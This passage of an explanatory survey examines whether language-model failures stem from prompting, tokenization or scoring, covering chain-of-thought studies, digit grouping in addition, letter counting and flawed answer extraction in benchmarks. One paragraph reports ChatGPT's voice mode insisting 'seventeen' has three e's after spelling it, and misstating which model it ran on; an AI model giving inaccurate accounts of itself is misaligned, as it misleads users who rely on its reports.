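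Hendrycks and colleagues had a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights write a full solution before its answer, and accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes made the rest of the solution go wrong. They didn't try this on the largest GPT-3 because eight full solutions would not fit in its prompt. Instead, they showed it eight problems with only the final answers, and it scored 5.2%. Nobody yet knew whether a model of that size would write useful steps without special training.

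### Five words in place of worked examples

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a language model would write out its steps if the prompt contained a few worked solutions. An ordinary few-shot prompt might include a question about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, followed by the answer, 11. Their version put the working before the answer: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the example with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

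Eight examples with written-out steps raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly, which fits what Hendrycks and colleagues had seen in GPT-2. Scores on problems that needed only one step rose very little, and some fell.

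A prompt with worked solutions might supply the method, in which case "assisted" would be the right verdict. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) addressed this possibility by replacing the worked solutions with the sentence "Let's think step by step."

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" used two prompts for each problem. In one problem from MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step word problems, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of candy with 6 pieces in each and gives 5 boxes to his little brother. The question is how many pieces he still has. The first prompt was the problem followed by "Let's think step by step" as the opening of the answer. The model continued that Kaleb had bought 84 pieces, given away 30, and still had 54. The second prompt contained the first prompt, the model's working, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals)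 is". The model completed the sentence with 54, and a program recorded the first number in the completion. In the comparison condition, "The answer (arabic numerals) is" came straight after the problem, so the model had to give a number at once.

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
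|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Two examples with steps | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the phrase | 92.8 | 51.5 |

Eight examples with bare answers showed the model what kind of reply was wanted, but they raised scores far less than the phrase "Let's think step by step" did. This suggests that the model did not fail mainly because it misunderstood the task. On GSM8K, two worked examples were hardly better than the phrase. Worked examples also had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples about common sense, the MultiArith score rose only to 27.0%. The phrase also helped PaLM, whose score rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

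Kojima and colleagues read 50 correct answers from the model and found good reasoning in 47. In some of the wrong answers, the model had solved the problem but then kept calculating. For example, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the Ferris wheel, and the model had to find how much he spent on the ride. It correctly calculated that the 9 tickets he used cost 81 dollars, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had spent on all his tickets and answered 36.

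### Twelve tests and two ways of asking for the answer

Kojima and colleagues tested the step-by-step phrase on twelve sets of questions. Their main experiments specified the answer format, with wording such as "The answer (Yes or No) is". They repeated nearly all the tests with the plainer "The answer is" (after the steps, "Therefore, the answer is"). Each cell below gives the percentage correct without the step-by-step phrase and then with it.

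| Test | Format specified | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (easy sums) | 74.6 → 78.0 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
| AddSub (easy sums) | 72.2 → 69.6 | 77.0 → 74.7 |
| MultiArith | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| AQUA (algebra, five choices) | 22.4 → 33.5 | 22.4 → 31.9 |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 58.8 → 62.1 | 58.7 → 63.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |
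| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 31.3 → 52.4 | 29.7 → 52.9 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 → 57.6 | not tested |
| Coin flips (yes or no) | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |

Eight of the twelve tests show a gain that does not depend on the wording of the request, though the gain on SVAMP is small. The exceptions are the two sets of easy arithmetic problems, most of which don't need several steps, and the two tests of common sense.

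Writing out steps could lead the model to wrong answers on common-sense questions. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model correctly answered a child's room without steps. With steps, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered a house.

Each coin-flip question says that a coin starts heads up and that four people in turn either flip it or don't, then asks whether it is still heads up. Guessing would get about half of these right, so inability to follow the flips cannot by itself explain a score of 12.8%. A likely cause is that the scoring program looked for the first "yes" or "no" in the reply, and would have given no credit to a reply with neither. With the plain wording, the score without steps was 53.8%, close to guessing. Asking for steps then added 34 points, rather than the 79 suggested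 by the first comparison. On StrategyQA, the apparent gain of 42 points disappeared.

Two large improvements that appear in the first column of results to be due to the phrase came partly or wholly from how the experimenters asked for the answer. The conclusion about arithmetic still holds, because the gains were similar with both wordings of that request, at 61 and 57 points on MultiArith and 30 and 28 on GSM8K.

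### What the written steps do

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, L, which are successive stages of calculation. If the next token has to be the answer, the model has one pass through those layers to finish the problem, whether the problem takes one step or eight. Each token the model writes before the answer goes back in as input and adds another pass. After n tokens of working, the answer can therefore depend on a sequence of up to (n + 1) × L layers. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, similarly describes the effect as extending the model's computation beyond its layers.

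The tokens also store intermediate results. When the model computes how much candy Kaleb has left, 84 and 30 are already in the text, and only one subtraction remains. This would explain why writing out steps helps so little on one-step problems.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation alone could raise scores. They prompted PaLM and LaMDA, another large Google model, to write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation that the problem required. Accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the tokens have to record something useful, but it doesn't show that computation is unimportant, since the models had no reason to have learned to use dots.

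In another variation, the models gave the answer first and the working afterwards. Accuracy again stayed near the level for direct answers. If the working had helped only by prompting the models to recall relevant knowledge, examples that put it after the answer might have helped too. A third variation asked for only an equation. This improved scores on problems with one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

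Perhaps any encouraging remark would have worked? Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, where the score without a phrase was 17.7%:

- "First," on its own gave 77.3%, and "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5%.
- "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had proposed in 2021 without measuring its effect, gave 72.2%.
- "Let's think" gave 57.5%.
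- "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, and "It's a beautiful day" gave 13.1%.

The word "First," contains no encouragement or instruction, but worked solutions often begin with it, so a program that continues text will tend to follow it with a worked solution. The irrelevant remarks don't normally begin worked solutions. "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" scored 18.7%, which could mean either that the phrase didn't help or that the model followed the instruction to get the answer wrong. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, and a point or two of its score may be luck, but the near ties show that the gain didn't depend on one exact wording.

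### Worked examples with the wrong working

If worked examples taught the model how to solve problems, examples with bad reasoning should make it worse at solving them. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by rewriting the standard examples with bad reasoning. In one original, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten version notes that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

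In one study, text-davinci-002 attempted 800 GSM8K problems. It solved 15.4% after examples with no steps, 48.5% after examples with valid steps and 39.5% after examples with invalid ones. The paper describes such results as retaining over 80% of the performance. That is true of the score, but the invalid examples retained only 73% of the improvement, so valid reasoning did help. The order and relevance of the steps mattered more. The model solved 23.1% when the steps were in a scrambled order, and 11.0% when their numbers and wording were unrelated to the example's question, which was fewer than with no steps.

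When the model reached the right answer after seeing examples with invalid reasoning, its own steps were nearly always valid. It must have learned to reason validly in training, because the prompt contained hardly any valid reasoning to imitate.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison beyond GSM8K to the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because earlier models had scored below the average human on them. The team used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. Averaged over the tasks, Codex scored highest when the examples in its prompt had valid steps, slightly lower when the steps were invalid, and lowest when the examples gave answers alone. The team also found that earlier researchers' supposedly valid examples for at least three tasks contained mistakes, such as multiplying −61 by −3 and getting 123.

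Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that there is only questionable evidence that the gains come from logical reasoning. That seems too strong if it refers to the steps the model writes, which Wang and colleagues found to be mostly sound. It is more convincing if it refers to the examples in the prompt, though even the invalid examples were not entirely wrong. The one Schaeffer and colleagues print for true-or-false expressions begins with "Let's think step by step" and a correct reminder to evaluate brackets first, before its reasoning goes wrong. Some of the gain may have come from those parts. Schaeffer and colleagues also had the resources to test only one model.

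Both experiments and the success of the prompt "First," suggest that worked examples mostly show a large model what sort of text to produce. Adding a phrase that contains no arithmetic and could be used with any problem raised the low scores of text-davinci-002 and PaLM on multi-step arithmetic.

### How much did later training contribute?

The best-known figures come from text-davinci-002, and OpenAI had trained that model well beyond the original GPT-3, partly to make it follow instructions. The rise from 17.7% to 78.7% is still a fair comparison, because the weights were the same before and after. But it doesn't tell us what the GPT-3 of 2020 could have done. Kojima and colleagues tested that model too, and put the results in an appendix. These are percentages on MultiArith:

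| Model | Question only | With the phrase | Eight examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The original GPT-3 scored only 8.1% when given eight examples with bare answers. Adding the phrase helped, and worked examples helped a lot. So it would have been false to claim in 2020 that the model could do no multi-step arithmetic, but even with the best prompt in the comparison, it failed more than half of these fairly easy problems. It may have had little hidden ability on harder problems. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original GPT-3 gained little from chain of thought in preliminary tests.

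The figures can't show whether the later training taught the model arithmetic or made it more likely to write out what it could already do. Kojima and colleagues argue that OpenAI's published account of its instruction training describes nothing aimed at multi-step reasoning. They also acknowledge that the details of these models' training data were not public. Text-davinci-002 had newer data than text-davinci-001 and could have seen many more worked solutions.

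A more recent comparison is small but better controlled, because Google released Gemma-2-9B both with and without instruction training, and the two versions share the same design and size. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the version without instruction training solved 50% of a sample of GSM8K problems when given no examples and 76% when given three worked ones. The instruction-trained version solved 86.5%. Worked examples closed most of the gap without changing the model's weights. The sample had only 50 problems, so the first two scores each have a margin of error of 12 to 14 points. A model from 2024 may also have seen far more written solutions in its first stage of training than GPT-3 did, so the result doesn't carry over to models from 2020.

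Better-trained models also beat the forecast of 10¹⁶ weights. PaLM reached 74.4% on GSM8K in 2022 with eight worked examples and a majority vote over 40 sampled solutions. By 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could solve 88.6% from the bare question. It has about 7 billion weights, more than a million times fewer than the forecast required. The forecast is best described as outgrown, since the GPT-3 models it was based on never came near 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected that bigger models alone would not be enough, and that expectation has held up better than the size they calculated. Their discouraging result about steps also held up for the model they tested, since GPT-2 of the same size fell from 3.2% to 2.2% on MultiArith when Kojima and colleagues tried the phrase on it.

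### Does the phrase still help?

The 88.6% comes from *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), in which Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the GSM8K problems with and without the phrase. They also tried prompts with worked examples from the GSM8K training set. The last column gives the best score with up to 16 of these examples.

| Model | Question only | With the phrase | Best with worked examples |
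|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Starting the reply with "Let's think step by step" raised scores by about 2 points for Mathstral and Qwen, which had more training in mathematics or reasoning and generally wrote out steps anyway. Llama gained 14 points, and one of its failures suggests why. The problem was to find how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill, and the answer is 15 litres. Llama began with "16 liters", correctly worked out 15 halfway through its explanation, kept calculating, and went back to 16. The phrase makes a model less likely to give an answer before working it out. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that working written after the answer does almost nothing to raise scores.

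*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gives further evidence that the order matters. It tested a diffusion language model, which can fill in parts of a reply in any order instead of writing from left to right. With an instruction to think step by step, the model solved 72.9% of 247 GSM8K problems when it could fill in tokens in any order, and 85.4% when it had to complete the reply in blocks from left to right. Forbidding steps lowered accuracy to 45.7%, but the model hardly needed to be asked for them. An instruction that mentioned only the format of the final answer still produced written reasoning 96.4% of the time, at nearly the same length as the step-by-step instruction did.

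Asking for steps also raised the scores of newer models. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions that each chain together four smaller ones. One asks which party was founded in the home country of *Candida*'s playwright N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The playwright is Shaw, his country is Ireland and N is 35, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. When asked for a direct answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 49.2% of the questions right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55.4%. With a chain-of-thought prompt, they got 70.8% and 73.1%.

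These gains are large, but they come from comparing written steps with direct answers, so they don't measure what the phrase adds when a model is free to reply as it likes. Writing out steps helps a model combine facts it already has, but it can't supply missing ones. Averaged across models, steps added 21.9 points on questions where the model could answer all four parts separately, and nothing where it got three of the four wrong.

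OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against asking for a chain of thought from reasoning models such as o3, which write a long one unprompted. The guide says that "think step by step" may not improve performance and can sometimes hinder it. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano consistently did worse at writing code when told to reason first. The paper suggests that the instruction duplicates planning the models already do, which is plausible but untested.

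Results for models without such training vary by subject. *QuantumBench* (2025) tried the phrase on ten such models with quantum science problems and found generally limited gains. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) found no significant gain from chain-of-thought prompts on its tests.

Worked examples have become less useful faster than the instruction to reason step by step has. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested worked examples on GSM8K and MATH in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, always alongside that instruction. Strong recent models did about as well or better without the examples, even when the examples came from more capable models. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models were largely ignoring them. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still improved with examples,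 as GPT-3 had.

For some models, the examples now lower scores. Mathstral's developers reported 77.1% on GSM8K using the standard few-shot method, while Pushkin and colleagues got 83.8% by giving the model only the question. They think that imitating the examples' style of solution distracts a model that already has a good style of its own. A tester who still uses the prompt that revealed the ability in 2022 may now underestimate it.

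## Which failures came from how text is split into tokens?

Asking for steps changes what a language model writes before its answer, but some failures start earlier, in the tokenizer. This separate program splits the prompt into tokens before the model processes it. Users don't see where the splits fall, but they can move them with something as small as a comma.

### How a tokenizer cuts up words

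Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a large body of text, and joins the most common pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In the text "an ant can pant", the most common pair is *a* followed by *n*, which occurs four times, so the first new token is "an". The most common pair is now "an" followed by *t*, so the second new token is "ant", and "pant" is split into p|ant. After many rounds, common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones take several.

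The model receives each token as a number, which it uses to look up a list of learned values. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the numbers for these tokens don't show that "berry" contains two r's.

 

The best-known mistake of this kind was counting only two r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the model never received the word as a series of letters.

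*From Tokens To Agents* is right that the model receives tokens rather than letters, but the model could still learn which letters those tokens contain. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2, so a model that had learned the count for each token could answer correctly. It would have to learn these counts from indirect evidence, such as text that spells words out, and it would have to do so for many tokens, because capitals, spaces and punctuation change how a word is split. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry" that together use 22 different tokens.

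### Sums with the columns out of line

GPT-3's tokenizer treated numbers like words, so it split them inconsistently. For example, 710 might be one token and 711 two. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of up to three digits and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123|456|7, whereas commas group the digits from the right, as 1|234|567.

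When the cuts run from the right, the last chunk always holds the hundreds, tens and units. When they run from the left, the value of a chunk depends on the length of the number. An opening 123 stands for 1,230,000 in a seven-digit number and 12,300,000 in an eight-digit one. This matters when a sum has more digits than the numbers being added:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
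| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

In the right-hand column, each chunk of the answer is the sum of the two chunks above it, plus any carry. In the left-hand column, the chunks don't line up, so to produce 315, the model has to combine the last digits of 830 and 352 with the first two digits of 208 and 945, then add a carry from the digits after those.

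In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested whether accuracy in addition depends on whether the tokenizer cuts numbers from the left or the right. They gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 a set of 90 random additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples in the same format. The model got 75.6% right when the numbers had no separators and 97.8% when they had commas. The commas forced the tokenizer to cut from the right, because no token contains both a digit and a comma. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9% with the same change.

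The familiarity of commas in written numbers does not seem to explain the improvement, because accuracy hardly changed when Singh and Strouse replaced them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash marks, as in 8#302#080. The extra computation that added tokens give the model before it answers does not seem to explain it either. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not bring the improvement, and often lowered accuracy. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs did not bring it either, although they made the prompt almost as long as the version with commas.

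The mistakes also fit the tokenization explanation. On a larger set of 1,300 sums, with numbers split into tokens from the left, the model got about 94% right when the answer was as long as at least one of the numbers being added, but 8.25% right when it was longer than both. Nearly all the failures on these longer answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, so the error came just after the answer's first token. More carries make a sum harder for people, but they had no clear effect on the model's accuracy.

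Misaligned columns do not fully explain the errors, though. Among sums whose answer was as long as at least one of the two numbers being added, two thirds had numbers of different lengths, so their chunks did not line up with each other. The model still got at least nine in ten of those right. It seems to have needed only one number to line up with the answer.

Prompting clearly overturned this failure, because the weights were the same, the sums were random, and the commas gave the model neither the answer nor a method for adding. The model could also add the commas itself. When the examples showed each sum being rewritten with commas before being answered, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. Using commas only in the answer helped much less.

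Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. It was less severe in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but worse again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. Models such as PaLM and the first two generations of Llama avoid the problem because their tokenizers make each digit a separate token.

### Do tokens explain miscounted letters?

Separators can split letters, as well as digits, into individual tokens. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to count one of the letters in random strings of a's and b's. Some prompts ran the letters together, so the tokenizer grouped several into each token, while others used quotation marks and commas to make every letter its own token. The table gives the percentage of correct counts of the letter *a*, with and without written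 steps.

| Length of string | Joined, no steps | Separated, no steps | Joined, with steps | Separated, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |

Separating the letters greatly improved accuracy when the model wrote out its steps, but barely changed it on the longer strings when the model had to answer immediately. Writing out steps without separating the letters lowered accuracy on the longer strings, presumably because the model was counting letters it could not identify. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which always wrote out its steps, started higher and gained less on short strings. Its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 94.9% with commas between the letters.

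The prompt that asked for steps told the models to keep a running count. This gave them the method, so a high score with that prompt counts as assisted. The comparison between joined and separated letters is still fair because both used that prompt. But separators can also help for reasons unrelated to merged letters, which is a more serious problem. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), three of five small models miscounted repeated items separated by spaces, although the tokenizer had merged none of them. Replacing the spaces with commas raised the scores of two of the three from 0% to 100%.

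Random strings also differ from real words, because a model has had little chance to learn which letters are in a token such as "abaa", whereas "berry" appears many times in its training data. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested open models on 500 real words, bypassing the tokenizer to feed in each word one letter at a time. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Unfamiliarity with single letters is probably not the reason, because the same models could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones when the reviews were split into characters.

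This result does not refute the tokenizer explanation, although Xu and Ma thought it did. Their questions did not ask the model to work in steps, and Zhang and colleagues also found that separating the letters helps much less without steps. Together, the experiments suggest that the model needs both access to the letters and a way to keep count.

Other evidence suggests that the main difficulty is counting rather than tokenization. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models made mistakes in more than half. The models rarely listed letters that were absent, and their errors were concentrated on letters that occurred more than once. Error rates were similar for two r's inside one token and one r in each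 of two tokens, whereas the first case should be harder if the main problem were that tokens hide letters.

However, a model can give the right count for a letter that appears once without counting, by answering "1" whenever the letter is present. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this habit in small open models. On a set of words where the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, models from the Qwen and Gemma families mostly answered "1", and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

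Counting a letter and finding it may depend on tokens to different degrees. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on strings of four to ten characters, allowing only a number as the reply. The models averaged 77.3% on counting a given letter, 43.6% on finding its first position and 32.4% on finding its last. The paper then correlated correct answers with features of each word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that accuracy falls perfectly linearly as the feature increases.

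Accuracy at counting a letter had an average correlation of −0.307 with the number of times the letter occurred and only −0.048 with the number of tokens in the word. Accuracy at finding a letter's position fell as the token containing it got longer. In GPT-4o, the best model tested, token length had the strongest correlation with this accuracy, at −0.245 for first positions and −0.259 for last positions. Averaged over all seven models, the correlation was weaker, and accuracy for first positions was more strongly correlated with how far into the word the letter came. It makes sense that tokenization would affect finding letters more than counting them, since a model could know that "berry" has two r's without knowing where they are.

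These correlations can't rule out the tokenizer as a cause of miscounting. The models received every word as tokens, so the correlations only reflect differences between ways of splitting words. They don't show how well the models would count if they received individual letters.

Rabe and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained pairs of small models on the same data with the same tokenizer, but in one model of each pair they added information about each token's spelling to the token's learned values. In the largest pair, where each model had just under a billion weights, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. Missing information about letters therefore caused some of the failures, but the model that had this information still got nearly three quarters of its answers wrong.

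Larger models may have the information needed to count letters but fail to use it. Datta and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict how many times a letter appears in a word from a model's internal activity. At most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on words outside their training data, even when the model's own answer was wrong. The last layers then tended to shift probability from the correct number to the model's habitual answer.

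However, such probes can rely on shortcuts. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) notes that only fairly long words can contain the same letter three times, so a probe that detects length can predict counts well. At first, probes in that study beat the shortcuts in only 2 of 16 models. With words chosen to remove the main shortcuts, they beat the baseline in 14. Datta and colleagues don't mention matching words by length, so their 80% may be too high, but the finding that models hold some information about letter counts looks sound.

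### Spelling the word or learning the answer

Asking a model to spell "strawberry" before counting makes it write the letters as separate pieces of text, which it can then go through one by one. The spelling has to come from what the model learned in training. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o, which counted letters correctly in 82.4% of words when asked plainly, came close to 100% with chain-of-thought prompts. Four rewordings of the question, and a fifth prompt from Anthropic's tool for improving prompts, had not solved the problem. The claim that GPT-4o could not count the letters in ordinary words is therefore overturned, but it took a different kind of prompt rather than a better-worded question. (Models trained on code also solved the tasks by writing short Python programs, which counts as assisted if someone else runs the program.)

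In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on thousands of words labelled with their number of r's. On 7,790 other words, its failure rate at counting r's fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. Failures at counting m's, which the training did not cover, fell from 11.77% to 1.60%, but failures at counting a's hardly changed. If the training had only taught the model which tokens contain an *r*, it should not have helped with *m*. So some of the gain came from a more general improvement, which the model either learned in training or was already capable of before it.

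Training a model on one letter-counting task does not reliably improve its performance on another. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count a given letter, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the *different* letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

A model trained on one famous question could answer it correctly without counting. Rabe and colleagues present chatbot replies from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models specifically on the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". The replies are suggestive, but only a developer could confirm this from the training data. Anyone else has to test whether a model can count letters by asking about less famous words.

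Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users found that it miscounted the letters in "blueberry", according to Sherwood News. In November, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but made mistakes on made-up words and misspellings. Google's Gemini answered wrongly when they added an extra *r* to "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 also made mistakes on variations of the question. These examples were selected from a few deliberate attempts to cause mistakes, so they show that the weakness remained but not how common it was.

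Even the original question was not reliably solved. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry". This does not necessarily contradict the November results, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question and may not always use the same model. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's. TechRadar (2026) reported that users promptly made it fail with "cranberry", which also has three r's and ends in the same five letters. A model that had learned to count the letters in "strawberry" should have had little trouble with "cranberry", so it seems more likely that the model had memorised the answer, though a few users' posts can't establish this.

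Spelling the word doesn't guarantee a correct count either. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's. It then spelled the word correctly, with all four, and repeated that there were three. It spelled the word only after answering, and in arithmetic, steps written after the answer had helped little. The voice mode also said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't in this case. The video is therefore not evidence that GPT-6 would have made the same mistake.

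## When did the scoring, and not the model, produce the failure?

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can have thousands of items, so testers seldom read all the replies. Instead, a program usually decides whether each answer is right. If the program marks correct answers wrong, a model that has the ability can get the same score as one that lacks it.

### From a reply to a score

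The tester puts each question into a template, which may ask for the answer in a particular form, such as a single letter. Software cuts off the reply if it exceeds a fixed number of tokens. A program then looks for the answer in the reply and compares it with the answer key.

Suppose a test question is whether a wooden (A), metal (B) or plastic (C) spoon will heat up fastest in hot soup. The model outputs, "Metal conducts heat better than wood (A) or plastic (C), so the correct answer is B."

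| Rule for finding the answer | What the rule finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first character | M | Wrong |
| Take the first letter in brackets | A | Wrong |
| Take the letter after "answer is" | B | Right |

The other steps can also cause the same answer to be marked wrong. A limit of ten tokens would cut off the reply before it reached B. A template that asked for the material might produce "metal", which doesn't match a key containing only letters. In mathematics, a strict comparison rejects 0.5 if the key has 1/2. Sometimes the question is flawed, as with the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

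Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, measured the effect of the length limit and of the comparison with the answer key. They gave 150 competition mathematics problems to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen replies and 5 of the 300 DeepSeek replies stopped before giving a final answer. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 for DeepSeek, all five of those replies reached an answer, but only three of the answers were right, so a reply cut off by the limit would not always have been right with more room.

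Under the original marking, DeepSeek scored 7.89 points lower than Qwen at the shorter limit. Yang and Hou had three other language models check answers that the marking program had rejected. When they accepted the answers that all three judged correct, DeepSeek scored 6.89 points higher than Qwen. The check covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected replies but only 24 of Qwen's 77. This imbalance has little effect on the comparison, because 49 of the unchecked Qwen replies had no final answer to check, and accepting the other four would add less than a point to Qwen's score.

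The length limit is another reason to doubt the new ranking. Those 49 replies are 10.9% of Qwen's total, more than DeepSeek's lead. Yang and Hou did not give Qwen the longer limit on these problems, and the ranking might well change again if they did.

### A scorer that looked at the first character

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit of small language models published in May, found a much larger error. In one test, five models with between 3 and 8 billion weights answered 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The models averaged 79.6% with four prompts that led straight to an answer. The average fell to 14.2% with a fifth prompt, which told them to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

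Guessing would score about 25%, and all five models scored below that. A model that knew no science should not do so much worse than chance on 500 questions, so the low scores suggested that something was wrong with the test.

The scoring program accepted the first character of a reply if it was a valid option letter. Otherwise, it searched for a letter alone on a line. But a model that reasons first tends to begin with a word such as "The", "Let" or "First", and the models mostly put their answer inside a sentence. The program therefore marked most replies wrong, regardless of the answer.

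Karmakar and Chatterjee ran a different program on the same replies. It looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is" followed by a letter, and average accuracy rose to 75.5%. On average, this recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy. The lowest recovery was 76.4%, for Qwen-2.5-7B. That model sometimes repeated a letter until it ran out of tokens, and the new program failed on those replies too.

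They also tried adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and making the model choose one of the four letters. This raised the average to 80.8%, slightly above the average for the other four prompts. The first fix is better evidence, though, because it changed only the scoring. The second gave the model another chance to answer, and a forced choice among four letters is sometimes right by luck.

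This example shows how badly scoring can go wrong, but it doesn't overturn an earlier claim, because nobody had published the 14.2% as a finding about what these models know. The low score on coin flips in Kojima and colleagues' tests probably had a similar cause.

### Fifty tokens and a box

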